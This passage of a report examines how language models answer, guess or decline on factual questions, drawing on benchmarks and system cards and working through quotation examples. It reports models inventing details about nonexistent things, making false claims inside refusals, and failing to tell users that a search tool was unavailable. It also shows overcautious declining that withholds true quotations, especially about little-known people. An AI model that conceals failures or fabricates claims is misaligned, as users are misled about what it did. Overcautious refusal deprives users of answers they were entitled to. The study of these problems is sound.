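OpenAI's SimpleQA was an early standard test of how well models give short factual answers from what they learned in training. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA had wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics, and built a cleaner set of 1,000 questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on this set rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which predates the current Gemini 4. Accuracy alone does not show how many of the other 27.9% Gemini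 3 Pro declined to answer and how many it got wrong.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of questions on academic and industry subjects, whose main index penalises a wrong guess more than a refusal. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first on this index and on accuracy, but only 15th on a separate measure of how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly.

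A made-up example shows how one model can give both more right answers and more wrong ones than another. Model A gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 6. Model B gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 48. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, A scores 46 and B scores 28. But A answered wrongly on 80% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 20% for B. If the questions were requests for quotations, A would give users more real quotations than B, but also twice as many false ones.

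Recent Claude models show the same tension. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, that model got 60.1% of one set of hard questions right and was unsure about 12.9%. That leaves 27% wrong, or nearly a third of the answers it attempted.

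OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), two Stanford researchers said that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

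Another test in the card is closer to what may have gone wrong at Ars Technica and The New York Times. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra did. A user who knows the search failed has reason to distrust any quotation in the answer.

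### Refusals that still make claims

A benchmark can count a response as a refusal even if the response contains false statements. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 21 models about more than 60,000 things that do not exist, so any answer that treats one of them as real is an invention. They made the names by recombining parts of real ones, as in "Dock Hill miners' strike", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens.

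They inspected 64 refusals by hand. In 23 (35.9%), the model also made specific factual claims about related things, and 11 (17.2%) contained false information. A model asked for Varden's words might say that it has no record of them, then add that she opposed the bridge repair at a conference she never attended. The refusal would count as a success even though the model had attributed a false opinion to her.

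The wording of the question also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 3% of the invented technical terms as real when asked whether they existed, and 35% when asked what they meant. "What did Varden say about the bridge?" implies that she said something, so a model might invent less if the user first asked whether she had spoken about it.

More capable models were not always better at declining. Llama 3 70B gave meanings for 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The reasoning models in the test also did worse than most of the others. Jung and Gonen cite a similar result from AbstentionBench, a 2026 collection of many kinds of unanswerable questions, where training models to reason made them worse at declining. But OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B invented less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

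Models that declined more often when asked about invented things also tended to decline more when asked about real ones, and this link was much stronger for rare things (a correlation of 0.76) than for common ones (0.32). This suggests that a model may treat a little-known councillor much as it treats a person who does not exist, though the evidence is indirect because the benchmark covers terms, events, places and creative works but not people.

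### How later training can reinforce a false statement

Post-training can also make a model less likely to decline. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In their example, the right answer to a question is Mount Everest. While reasoning, the model writes that Everest is in Arizona, retracts this and then answers correctly. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes the whole output more probable, including the false statement.

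Researchers trained six open models and saved copies at intervals. They collected false statements that led up to a right answer in each model's reasoning, and turned each statement into a multiple-choice question. After training rewarded a false statement, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was only 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. Retracting a statement made almost no difference to how well the models learned it.

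In another version of the test, the right choice was "None of the above". The models picked it 7.23 points less often after training had rewarded the false statement. The false statements also lasted through a second round of training.

Atmakuru and Goyal point out that a multiple-choice test does not show that a model would write these statements unprompted, but they did find that the models gave the statements a higher probability after the reward. The effect was generally stronger on questions that the models seldom answered correctly, so it could be a particular problem for rarely printed remarks. Nobody has tested this, but a model trying to work out who made a remark might try several false wordings before it named the right speaker, and the reward would then reinforce all of them.

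Developers could check every statement in the reasoning, not just the final answer. That would be expensive, and it might discourage models from considering and then rejecting possibilities, a habit that helps them in mathematics and programming.

### What a stricter threshold costs

None of these trials measured quotations. The nearest evidence comes from Usman's customer-call form, on which GPT-5.5 never made up a quote. But that test contained no real quote to find, so it could not show how many real quotes a cautious model would withhold.

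In the October 2026 comparison, raising the selector's threshold from 65% to 85% on TriviaQA, which tests ordinary facts, reduced wrong answers from about 7 to 2 per 100 questions, but it also reduced right answers from about 34 to 19.

An example about quotations has to use made-up numbers. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for a person's exact words and would get 60 right if it answered them all. It estimates a 90% chance of being right on 40 requests, 60% on another 30 and 20% on the remaining 30, and these estimates are accurate. Half the requests are about little-known people, with 10 in the 90% group, 15 in the 60% group and 25 in the 20% group.

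| Rule | True quotations | False quotations | Declined | True, little-known people | False, little-known people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 23 | 27 |
| Decline below 50% confidence | 54 | 16 | 30 | 18 | 7 |
| Decline below 80% confidence | 36 | 4 | 60 | 9 | 1 |

The first threshold removes 24 false quotations and loses only 6 true ones. Raising it to 80% removes another 12 false quotations but loses 18 more true ones. That is worthwhile only if a false quotation does more than one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good. A newspaper or a lawyer would probably accept that loss. Someone trying to find a half-remembered line might not, because even a wrong version could help them search for the real one.

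The strict rule reduces false quotations most for little-known people, from 27 to 1, but it also removes 14 of their 23 true quotations, compared with 10 of 37 for well-known people. A reporter relying on such a model for a story about the bridge would get the mayor's words more easily than those of a shop owner who spoke at the same meeting, and might end up quoting only the mayor.

The loss may also fall unevenly on equally famous people, because accuracy differed between racial groups in the AttriBench tests. If a model's confidence follows its accuracy, a single confidence threshold would withhold more quotations from Latino and Asian authors than from White authors.

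A missing quotation usually harms the person concerned less than a false one. It does even less harm if the model, after declining to quote, searches for a source or directs the user to a record such as the council's minutes. These steps help the shop owner only if someone wrote down what she said and put it online.
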